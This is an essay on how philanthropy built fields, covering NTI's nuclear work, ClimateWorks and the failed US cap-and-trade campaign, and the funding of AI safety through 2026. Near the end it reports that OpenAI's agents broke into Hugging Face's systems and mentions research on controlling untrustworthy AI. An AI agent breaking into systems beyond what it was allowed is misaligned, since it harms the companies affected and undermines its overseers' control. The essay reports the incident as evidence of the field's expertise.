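Having one founding donor made NTI fast. Three men on a phone call could commit $5 million within days, while many foundations would have waited for the next board meeting. NTI could also do things that had not been done before. Fearing undue influence, the IAEA had refused money from non-governmental groups until it accepted an early NTI grant for guarding nuclear material. That precedent later made it easier for NTI to pay for the Vinca clean-up through the agency.

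NTI's access to governments came mainly from Nunn. The Vinca plan stalled after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Nunn twice telephoned the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, to revive it. Nunn first raised the fuel bank with Kazakhstan's president when they sat together at a dinner. Turner wanted to abolish nuclear weapons as quickly as possible, but he told Hall in a 2021 interview for NTI that he also appreciated Nunn's step-by-step approach. A founder who insisted on abolition from the start would probably have found it harder to work with the State Department.

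Vinca cost NTI $5 million and Buffett paid for the fuel bank, so neither project needed $50 million a year from Turner. The shortfall may have prevented other projects, but it is impossible to know which.

NTI could have avoided much of the exposure. If Turner had handed over all $250 million of shares in January 2001 and NTI had sold them at once, an endowment paying out 5 per cent a year would have produced $12.5 million annually. That is about nine-tenths of the $13.7 million a year that NTI spent on average from 2011 to 2016. Because Turner instead promised to pay later in one company's shares, NTI's funding depended on that company's share price. AI safety groups whose donors hold shares in AI companies can face the same risk.

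Turner's losses also affected the rest of the field. NTI was supposed to bring new money to nuclear security, but it came to rely partly on the same foundations as everyone else. Grantable lists $4.2 million from the MacArthur Foundation between 2020 and 2023 and $3.3 million from Carnegie between 2021 and 2024. In 2018, MacArthur gave NTI $23,600 for briefings in Saudi Arabia.

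## Did top-down climate philanthropy work?

Climate foundations tried to act with the speed and focus of a single founding donor by pooling their grants and letting one expert staff decide how to spend them. They founded two organisations on this model, the Energy Foundation in 1991 and ClimateWorks in 2008. They then put much of their effort into passing a single American bill, which the Senate never voted on.

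### One place to apply

The Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation set up the Energy Foundation with large block grants, and Hewlett, Packard and others joined later. It regrants their money to groups that promote renewable energy and energy efficiency. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) writes that donors avoided paying twice for the same work and grantees could apply to one funder instead of several. Much of the work concerned decisions that few voters follow, such as how much renewable electricity a state requires its utilities to buy. The Energy Foundation takes credit for such requirements in dozens of states.

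The arrangement also gave a small staff a lot of power. Mark Dowie, who wrote a history of American foundations, argued in 2002 that the Energy Foundation favoured business-friendly policies and neglected consumer groups' concerns in its work on electricity market reform. Grantees who questioned its aims were allegedly warned that they might lose their funding. They had few other sources of money, because other large funders had delegated their choices to the same staff. However, a 2007 analysis by Delfin and Tang found that grants from the Energy Foundation and its allies went to local activists as well as to moderate national groups.

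### Ranking measures by the tonne

In 2006 Hewlett and several other funders hired consultants to work out where climate grants would do the most good. California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), the resulting report, drew on advice from more than 150 experts. Like MacArthur's later big bet on nuclear materials, it worked backwards from a target. The consultants calculated that to keep warming below 2°C, greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 would have to be at least 30 billion tonnes lower than projected, a cut of about half.

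The consultants judged a long list of possible measures by three criteria. The first was lock-in: a long-lived plant or building commits its owners to decades of emissions. China was then building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week, and each would run for more than 50 years. The second was the cost per tonne. Foundations could skip many mid-priced improvements because companies would make them anyway once they had to pay for their emissions. The third was location. Nearly half of the possible reductions were in the United States, the European Union, China and India, so the consultants concentrated on those four, plus the forests of the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia.

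The surviving measures could avoid about 11 billion tonnes a year by 2030. The consultants thought this would take about $600 million a year in grants, on top of the $210 million that foundations were already giving. The table shows some of their estimates for the priority regions. The last column divides the tonnes by the midpoint of each cost range.

| Measure | Tonnes avoided in 2030 | Grants needed per year | Tonnes per dollar |
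|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting tropical forests | 2.0 billion | $10–20 million | 133 |
| Capturing carbon at coal plants | 1.3 billion | $30–40 million | 37 |
| Alternatives to coal power | 1.5 billion | $40–50 million | 33 |
| Efficient new buildings and appliances | 1.7 billion | $90–100 million | 18 |
| Improving existing buildings and replacing old appliances | 0.6 billion | $30–40 million | 17 |
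| Reducing car use | 0.2 billion | $40–50 million | 4 |
| Passing strong carbon laws | No estimate | $60–70 million | – |

New and existing buildings are almost equal per dollar, at 18 and 17 tonnes, but the consultants made new buildings the priority and recommended almost three times as much money for them. They did so because of lock-in. A developer who puts up a badly insulated office block commits its tenants to half a century of wasted energy, whereas an existing block can still be improved in ten years' time.

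This calculation leaves out the chance of success. Suppose strict codes for new buildings had a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a programme to improve existing buildings had a 90 per cent chance. The expected returns would then be about 9 tonnes per dollar for new buildings and 15 for existing ones, reversing their order. The consultants gave no tonnage for carbon laws, which depended most on political support, though they considered these laws essential. They advised foundations to educate voters and build coalitions, but they also thought the only open questions about an American carbon price were "when" and "how".

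The ranking also depended on guesses about technology. Carbon capture looked slightly better per dollar than the alternatives to coal, which included wind, solar and gas. Wind and solar have since become the cheapest new sources of electricity in much of the world, while very few coal plants capture their carbon.

### A billion dollars and a grid

Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation created ClimateWorks in 2008 to carry out the plan and pledged it more than $1 billion over five years. This roughly doubled annual philanthropic spending on reducing emissions. Half the money came from Hewlett. The foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* calls the $500 million commitment the largest single grant in Hewlett's history.

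The first chief executive, Hal Harvey, had run the Energy Foundation in its first decade, then moved to Hewlett's environment programme, and represented Hewlett on the committee of funders behind *Design to Win*. Harvey knew the field as well as anyone, but his roles also meant that few people had worked on the plan who weren't already committed to this way of working.

ClimateWorks paid the consultancy McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop its strategy. That is almost twice what Hewlett spent on its entire nuclear programme. The planners divided the world into six regions and the economy into five sectors, then estimated how many tonnes of emissions ClimateWorks could cut in each of the 30 squares of the resulting grid. Staff called the grid the "Sudoku", according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020), an article in the trade publication Inside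 Philanthropy.

A grid like this suits a building code, which affects one sector in one country. It suits a national carbon law or a treaty less well, since either would affect many squares at once but may fail completely. ClimateWorks invested heavily in both kinds of work. In its two largest political efforts, it sought an international agreement at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009 and a cap-and-trade law in the United States.

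### The campaign for a carbon cap

The campaigners had good reasons to choose cap and trade. Economists liked it, and a 1990 law that used it against acid rain had passed with bipartisan support. Both presidential candidates in 2008 supported some version of it, and the Republican, John McCain, had sponsored carbon bills. A coalition of large companies and environmental groups published a detailed proposal in January 2009. Foundations paid for much of the supporting work at national environmental organisations and policy groups.

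Between 2008 and 2011, the funders aligned with *Design to Win* gave more than $368 million for climate work of all kinds. In an earlier study, Nisbet found that 25 groups received more than half of this money. Almost all were professional national organisations that specialised in law, policy analysis and negotiation.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings about the bill and health reform. The Copenhagen conference ended without a binding agreement. One Senate compromise after another failed, and in July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version came close to the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

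### Why the Senate never voted

In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames the bill's failure on the lack of an organised public behind it. She compares the bill with health reform, which faced the same president, Congress and recession but became law in March 2010. Health reformers had learned from a defeat in 1993–94, and their largest new investment was a coalition with members in states and towns across the country, which pushed Democrats from the left. Climate campaigners wanted to repeat their success of 1990, so they invested in bargaining with companies and in advertising. When the Tea Party turned out its supporters, the climate campaigners hastily put together a publicity campaign.

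The journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley reached a related conclusion in *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013). As Nisbet summarises them, analysts in this camp criticised the funders for believing that compromise with industry was the best way to pass a law, and for treating the public as "a kind of background chorus". Skocpol's account is not independent of theirs, because she consulted the journalists and drew on their interviews. But she is kinder to the campaigners, and thinks their plan looked reasonable when Obama took office and failed because the Republican Party was moving sharply to the right.

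The comparison with health reform has a weakness, though. Democrats could pass health reform on their own, and all 60 members of their Senate caucus voted for it in December 2009. They could not pass cap and trade alone, because Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to oppose it. In the House, about 17 per cent of the Democrats who voted opposed the bill. If Democratic senators had split in the same proportion, ten would have voted no, and the bill would have needed ten Republicans to reach 60 votes. In the end, no Republican senator would support it. Skocpol herself writes that Senate rules and regional divisions among Democrats made the failure, in one respect, "quite unsurprising".

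Many campaigners blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or President Obama. Skocpol answers that the climate and health bills both advanced in 2009 despite the recession, and that Obama helped round up House votes for the climate bill months before he did the same for health reform. When campaigners asked the White House to do more, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans". Her answer about Obama is convincing, but the recession probably mattered more than she allows. A carbon cap works by making fossil energy more expensive, and when unemployment is near 10 per cent, voters are much less likely to accept that than subsidised health insurance.

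Others blamed the opponents of cap and trade. Mary Anne Hitt of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, pointed to the coal lobby, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013). Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) notes that the gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether climate change was a threat grew from about 25 points in 2001 to about 50 in 2010. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that this radicalisation was the root cause of the failure and that few people in Washington had foreseen it. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group, expected the press to prefer a story about environmentalists' mistakes to a duller one about Senate procedure.

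By early 2010 the bill would probably have failed whatever the foundations did. They can fairly be criticised for having earlier backed a plan that needed Republican votes, with no alternative when those votes disappeared. A grassroots movement might have helped, but nobody has shown that it would have won over senators from coal states. Organisers would also have had to start building it years earlier, and *Design to Win* appeared less than two years before the House vote.

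### ClimateWorks becomes a service body

Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years. Gayle Peterson, who wrote it, later called the organisation "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". She found that it lacked a clear structure, did not listen well to others and had not allowed for changes in public attitudes. It had also failed in one of its main purposes, attracting other funders.

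Charlotte Pera took over ClimateWorks in 2012 and gave it a more modest role. That November, about 20 people from the three founding foundations met to discuss what to do next. The meeting grew into the Funders Table, where staff from roughly 20 institutions now compare plans without having to follow a common one. ClimateWorks also began tracking which foundations fund what, advising other donors, and paying for international work that nobody else covered. In 2019 it spun off a free advisory service for wealthy people who want to give to climate work.

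ClimateWorks's budget shrank too. It awarded about $128 million in grants in 2011, but from 2016 its total spending was between $76 million and $94 million a year. Its share of all climate giving by foundations fell from about half at the start to about 5 per cent by 2019. However, it still had net assets of $441 million at the end of 2024, according to its tax filing (ClimateWorks 2025).

The founders spread their pledge out over time rather than breaking it. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, reports that ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion from 2008, about $130 million a year, and that the Energy Foundation took in $940 million. He argues that the foundations failed to build popular support, but notes that much of this money went overseas. The failure of the American bill is therefore a poor measure of what the whole sum achieved.

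ClimateWorks later changed its target as well, from the largest possible cut by 2030 to net-zero emissions by 2050. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president and a ClimateWorks board member, recalled thinking, "We need to rethink the whole strategy." The new target changed which measures looked worthwhile, because even a ranking that seems purely technical can depend heavily on the date the funder picks. For example, replacing a coal plant with a gas plant cuts emissions quickly, but the gas plant has to close, or capture its carbon, before 2050. Removing carbon dioxide from the air does little by 2030 but may be unavoidable later.

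Not everyone thinks the change went far enough. In 2020 Edouard Morena, who has written a book on climate philanthropy, still saw "a very closed kind of network". He said groups that did not share the main funders' strategy struggled to get money. Many of ClimateWorks' largest grants were going to organisations with close ties to it or its founders. Kramer said ClimateWorks would end this funding within a year or two.

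### Where the money went after 2010

Shortly after Obama's re-election in 2012, Loewentheil found that the climate movement still had no new common strategy for passing a law. For a 2018 study of what foundations funded around that time, Nisbet collected 2,502 grants that 19 large foundations made for work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. The grants were worth $556.7 million, and he sorted each by its main purpose.

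| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilising the public | $151.5 million | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Other climate policy, including cities and adaptation | $91.4 million | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Transport | $21.0 million | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | $10.5 million | 2% |

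The funders almost completely abandoned carbon pricing. They gave less than $750,000 to promote a carbon tax or cap and trade, about one dollar in every 750. Larger sums went to cities, adaptation, low-income communities and fighting the fossil fuel industry. Smaller foundations outside the original alliance accounted for much of this change.

The response to Skocpol's criticism was more limited than the first line of the table suggests. Foundations spent $23.3 million on mobilising the public about climate change, but $18 million of that went to two recipients. MacArthur gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, one of the largest environmental organisations in the country, and Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the big national groups. Small local organisations got much less.

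Twenty organisations received $230.4 million, or 41 per cent of all the money, according to Nisbet's table, although he writes that they received more than half. That is still a high concentration, and the Sierra Club alone received almost 9 per cent. His data are also incomplete, because he found no public records for the Sea Change Foundation, an important member of the alliance, and only two years of grants for Bloomberg's foundation and for ClimateWorks.

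None of the 2,502 grants promoted nuclear power, and only about $1.3 million went to carbon capture. *Design to Win* had recommended $30–40 million a year for carbon capture, though across several countries. The foundations were evidently following their own preferences as well as the ranking. Nisbet thinks they should reconsider. One of his sponsors, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, may have agreed, since it had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*. Nisbet says his sponsors had no influence on the work, and other researchers can check his count against public records.

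### What the grants helped to achieve

The best returns seem to have come from technical standards. *Design to Win* lists several policies that foundations had supported, with estimates of the emissions they would avoid by 2030. Grants of $12 million for American appliance standards would avoid 330 million tonnes, and $23 million for state renewable energy requirements would avoid 550 million. In China, $1.2 million for efficiency standards and agreements with about 1,000 large industrial firms would avoid 590 million tonnes, or roughly 500 tonnes per dollar.

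These figures are far too high. They came from the Energy Foundation, which had made many of the grants, and they attribute the whole effect of each policy to the grants. They are also inconsistent. The return for Chinese car standards is 314 tonnes per dollar in the text and 97 in a table at the end.

Even so, the grants could still be good value if the estimates of their impact were far too high. If they deserved only 1 per cent of the credit, the Chinese industrial programme would have cost foundations about 20 cents per tonne and the American appliance standards less than $4. Companies in Europe's carbon market have paid many times that for each tonne they emit. The comparison excludes spending by governments and manufacturers, but that matters less for a foundation deciding how to spend its next million dollars.

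The grants in China paid for reviews of other countries' rules and put Chinese officials in touch with foreign experts. The government already wanted factories and cars to use less energy because it worried about productivity, air pollution and imported fuel. Without the grants, it might have adopted similar standards later or set them lower. Nuclear grantees also had the most influence when officials wanted roughly what they offered. In China, the climate funders did not need the support of 60 senators, as they did in the United States. Hewlett still funds the Energy Foundation's policy work there, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Energy Foundation*.

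The US campaign against coal plants is harder to judge. Nisbet counted $42 million in grants to oppose coal, including $20 million from Bloomberg's foundation and $15 million from MacArthur for the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign. By one estimate, Michael Bloomberg gave $164 million in total between 2011 and 2017, including political donations. The Sierra Club worked with local groups and sued to stop individual plants, so this was closer to the organising Skocpol wanted than anything in the cap-and-trade campaign.

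Coal supplied about 45 per cent of American electricity in 2010 and about 15 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, fracking made natural gas much cheaper, and old coal plants became expensive to keep running. Cheap gas probably closed more plants than the campaign did. It also helped the campaign, since a utility facing a lawsuit over an old plant is more likely to give in if it can replace the plant cheaply. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare plants the campaign targeted with similar ones it didn't.

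The largest success that foundations can partly claim is the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which provided about $370 billion for clean energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. It avoided the two main obstacles of 2010 because subsidies don't raise energy prices as a carbon cap does, and because Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bill passed there 51 to 50, with every Republican opposed and the vice president breaking the tie.

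The foundations' contribution was mostly indirect. Nisbet concluded in 2018 that climate advocates and their funders had clearly influenced the Democratic Party but had done little to move the country as a whole. That influence was valuable in 2022, when the party needed the votes of all its senators, including Joe Manchin from the coal state of West Virginia, to pass the Inflation Reduction Act. The act also depended on cheaper solar power, a new generation of activists, and two narrow Senate victories in Georgia that gave Democrats their majority. No one can say how much of the $370 billion would have been approved without the grants.

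The political scientists Karapin and Vogel argue that federal climate policies succeed when they are narrow, avoid mentioning the climate and impose no new costs on industry. *Unlearning climate change*, a review of their book, calls this a "litany of half-baked successes". The 2022 act only partly fits their theory. Its name concealed its purpose and companies liked its tax credits, but it was very broad.

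### What 2025 undid

Democrats had passed the act without Republican votes, and in July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it. Their budget law also passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. It ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and for home efficiency improvements at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects that had not started construction by 4 July 2026 have to be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits.

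Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture largely survived. Nuclear power and carbon capture had long had Republican supporters, but Nisbet found that the foundations spent nothing on nuclear power and next to nothing on carbon capture. Funders who wanted policies to outlast a change of government might have done well to support some that both parties liked, though the survival of these credits does not prove that grants would have protected wind and solar.

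Other losses were closer to the foundations' own projects. ClimateWorks, Hewlett and the Energy Foundation had supported a coalition of 20 groups that campaigned for a California rule requiring manufacturers to sell more zero-emission trucks. In June 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission California needed to enforce it, and the state sued. The July budget law cut the fines for breaking federal fuel-economy standards to zero. By 2007, foundations had spent $25 million on tightening those standards. The Environmental Protection Agency moved to withdraw the 2009 finding on which its greenhouse gas rules depend.

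Some achievements were harder to reverse. Federal law bars the government from weakening an appliance standard once it has taken effect, though the Trump administration proposed to relax several. The administration ordered a few coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, but it could not easily bring back the hundreds of units that owners had already shut. *Design to Win* treated lock-in as a danger, but it can also protect gains, because a new government can repeal a tax credit more easily than it can replace a demolished coal plant or remove a finished wind farm.

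China's standards did not depend on American elections, so a funder that had spread its money across several countries lost less in 2025 than one that had worked only in Washington.

### Giving since then

Climate philanthropy kept growing after its most ambitious plan failed. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that foundations gave between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion to limit climate change in 2019, and $6 billion in 2024, 30 per cent more than the year before. The 2007 figure of $210 million came from interviews with 28 mostly American foundations, so actual growth since then is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) estimates that foundations and individuals together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, or about 2.1 per cent of all giving worldwide. The range is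 wide because individuals' gifts are hard to track.

It is unclear how much ClimateWorks contributed to this growth. Its early attempt to recruit other funders failed, and most of the increase came after it stopped trying to direct them. Extreme weather, cheaper clean energy and new fortunes in technology would probably have brought in more donors anyway.

Early signs suggest that giving held steady or rose in 2025, but some donors cut back. Breakthrough Energy, founded by Bill Gates, closed its climate programme that March. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes a $3.5 million grant that became the main funding for a successor project on innovation.

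The money is still not going where *Design to Win* recommended. The paper argued that the potential was greatest in China and India, where governments could still influence how fast-growing cities were built. In 2024, more than 70 per cent of the foundation money meant for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Menon, who works at ClimateWorks, lists some of the reasons: boards restrict where their foundations may give, grants across borders are expensive to administer, and foundation staff know few organisations in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

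## How is the AI safety and governance field being built?

The first grants for AI safety were tiny compared with those for climate policy, and most took forms that Ford and MacArthur had used before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and it invited proposals. Almost 300 people and teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

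The average grant was about $190,000. Ruth Adams had made grants of about the same size at MacArthur in the 1980s, when a dollar bought twice as much. Like her, the institute spread the money over many disciplines because nobody knew which would turn out to be useful. Some projects tried to make AI systems learn what people want by watching them, and another studied how to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons.

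Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million when it saw that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. Its staff thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found funding elsewhere, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). They went ahead partly because they did not want the field's first formal call for proposals to discourage good academics. Even so, some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew after finalists heard that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, possibly because so small a grant wasn't worth the effort. The winners included relatively few projects on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

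### A centre at Berkeley and a think tank in Washington

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its leader was Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Successful attempts to build a field very often include new academic centres, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). The grant resembles Ford's first one to Harvard, since both funders chose a respected professor and paid for a limited period. But Ford's $3 million was worth about $16 million in 2016 dollars, and Ford followed it with an endowment. Open Philanthropy followed its grant with $12 million for five more years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). (Good Ventures is Tuna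 and Moskovitz's foundation.)

Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast that there was a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Later evaluators can check this forecast, even if the funder's own advisers do part of the judging.

Open Philanthropy gave core support to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent group with an unusual mathematical approach. The first grant, in 2016, was only $500,000 because Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the group's research agenda and found its work hard to judge. Then an outstanding machine-learning researcher strongly praised the group's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical,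 but in 2017 it gave the group $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. MacArthur had taken similar chances on independent writers whom a university might not have hired, but gave each of them much less money.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, had no close equivalent among the nuclear grants. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from influence over how OpenAI handled safety, rather than from the work the grant funded.

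In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Like NTI, CSET started with one donor and a well-connected former official. But its work was closer to that of the scholars whom Carnegie and MacArthur supported before the Soviet Union collapsed than to NTI's, because Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise years before it knew what officials would have to decide. Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept improving, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019).

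Open Philanthropy also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $38.9 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021). The grant nearly doubled what CSET's main funder had promised, whereas Turner's pledge to NTI lost most of its value within two years. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The largest older foundation to contribute was probably Hewlett, which gave $2 million for work on AI and cyber security, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019).

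### What the money buys in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and committed $352 million in August alone. By comparison, MacArthur's big bet on nuclear weapons came to $100.8 million over almost six years. However, Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing faster than spending because they include money grantees will spend over several years.

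The table shows some of the largest recent grants, taken from announcements by Coefficient Giving and the training organisation Kairos, and from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a platform for small AI safety grants.

| Recipient | Work | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Theory and experiments on alignment | $160 million | Not given |
| Redwood Research | Technical research, including ways to control untrustworthy AI systems | More than $70 million | Two years |
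| Epoch AI | Measuring and forecasting AI progress | $68 million | Three years |
| Kairos | Training, university groups and new organisations | $50 million | Two years |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses, and now small grants | $25.6 million | Three years |

Redwood will get at least $35 million a year, half as much again as NTI spent on all its work in 2025.

Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It wants to find strong theoretical reasons to trust a system, or to show why such reasons are hard to find, and plans to have AI do part of the work. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, leads it. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is about 29 times the Berkeley centre's first grant, partly because Resolution needs a lot of computing power and pays well above academic salaries.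 About a third of the money, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Other funders pay for similar work on a smaller scale. FAR.AI, a research group, raised over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). The Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for policy work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for reporting on AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).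 Incubators help founders start new groups. Catalyze Impact, for example, took eleven organisations through its London programme in the winter of 2024–25.

Small projects can still struggle to get funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the big funders are best at large grants to people they already know, and proposes a public database to help everyone else. According to Manifund, the project received 581 applications when it gave away its first $1 million in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 grants, averaging about $30,000.

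### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving has too few good applicants for large projects. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new organisations, with $200,000 to more than $200 million available for each. It also sends out talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It is partly looking for people it has never met, unlike Ford, which found its grantees among professors its staff had known for ten years.

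Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with industries that already have safety institutions. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. The comparison helps identify gaps, but many of these institutions work because the law gives them powers that grants can't provide. For example, a philanthropist can fund a team to investigate AI accidents but can't give it the power to force a company to hand over its records.

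Founders may also find it hard to tell whether their work is any good. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that nonprofits can't use revenue growth as a guide, and that even a company's revenue may not reflect its effect on safety.

Few people decide how to spend this money. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. ClimateWorks planned far more elaborately and still made a bad bet on American politics, but a mistaken $160 million grant costs much more than a mistaken fellowship.

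### Ford and MacArthur choose other problems

MacArthur and Ford have also entered the AI field, but mostly to work on different dangers. In October 2025 they and eight other foundations, including Packard, Mellon and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member makes grants in at least one of these areas, and some of the money goes through a shared fund. MacArthur also chose AI as the subject of a new "big bet", which focuses on who benefits from the technology at work and in the wider economy.

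The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes a coalition of humanities funders, opponents of inequality and supporters of fairer technology. Humanity AI and the safety funders apply the word "security" to very different priorities. Humanity AI's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, while the safety funders worry most about systems that people might lose control of or use to make a pandemic. Foundations also broadened the meaning of "security" after the Cold War, and in both cases the broader meaning suited causes they already supported.

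Humanity AI announced the first $18 million from its shared fund in May 2026. Nine organisations got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), another $3 million went to discussions of AI in public libraries. The fund set aside $10 million for community-led projects and invited applications from people who had not seen themselves as having a role in AI.

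The two groups may disagree about how to release AI. Among projects that build on AI models, Humanity AI (2026) gives priority to those using open models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought distributing AI widely might reduce its risks but might also increase them, because it could become important to keep some breakthroughs secret. But both groups want governments to hold AI companies to account, and a journalist or auditor funded by one may well find something the other needs.

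### What is known about results

As with nuclear weapons, the evidence on results is strongest for people and publications. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled to 600, and governance and other non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500. MacArthur's science initiative, by comparison, had aimed to add 100 professionals in six years and was expected to fall short. One commenter thought the AI count missed dozens of organisations. The count is probably too low, but part of the growth could come from a more thorough search for the later estimate.

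There is no precise count of AI safety and governance organisations, but one funder's grants give a rough idea of the field's size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started and mostly pays for, recommended grants to 114 organisations in its main 2026 round. Most of the fund's money goes to reducing AI risk.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a national commission on AI had cited its research. Former staff worked at the National Security Council and in Congress. CSET is the source for all of this, and a citation doesn't show that a report changed anyone's mind. But the jobs count as a result, because one aim of the original grant was to prepare people for government.

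AI companies also use the field's work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company would have found many qualified outsiders ten years earlier. But OpenAI chose its own investigators, so the case is better evidence of the field's expertise than of its power over AI companies.

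There is less evidence on how the field has affected laws and government bodies. In California, the political arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower law on transparency in 2025. The field clearly helped put the subject on the agenda, but legislators, labour groups and worried parents were also pressing for AI laws. In Britain, philanthropic funders and AI companies contribute to a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, run by the government's AI Security Institute. That money expands the institute's work but is little evidence of why the government created it. There seems to be no study of any AI law as careful as Soskis's account of Nunn-Lugar.

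Nobody can say whether the risk from AI is lower than it would have been without this funding. AI systems have become far more capable while the field has grown, so the risk could have risen even if every grant did some good.

### The argument over protest

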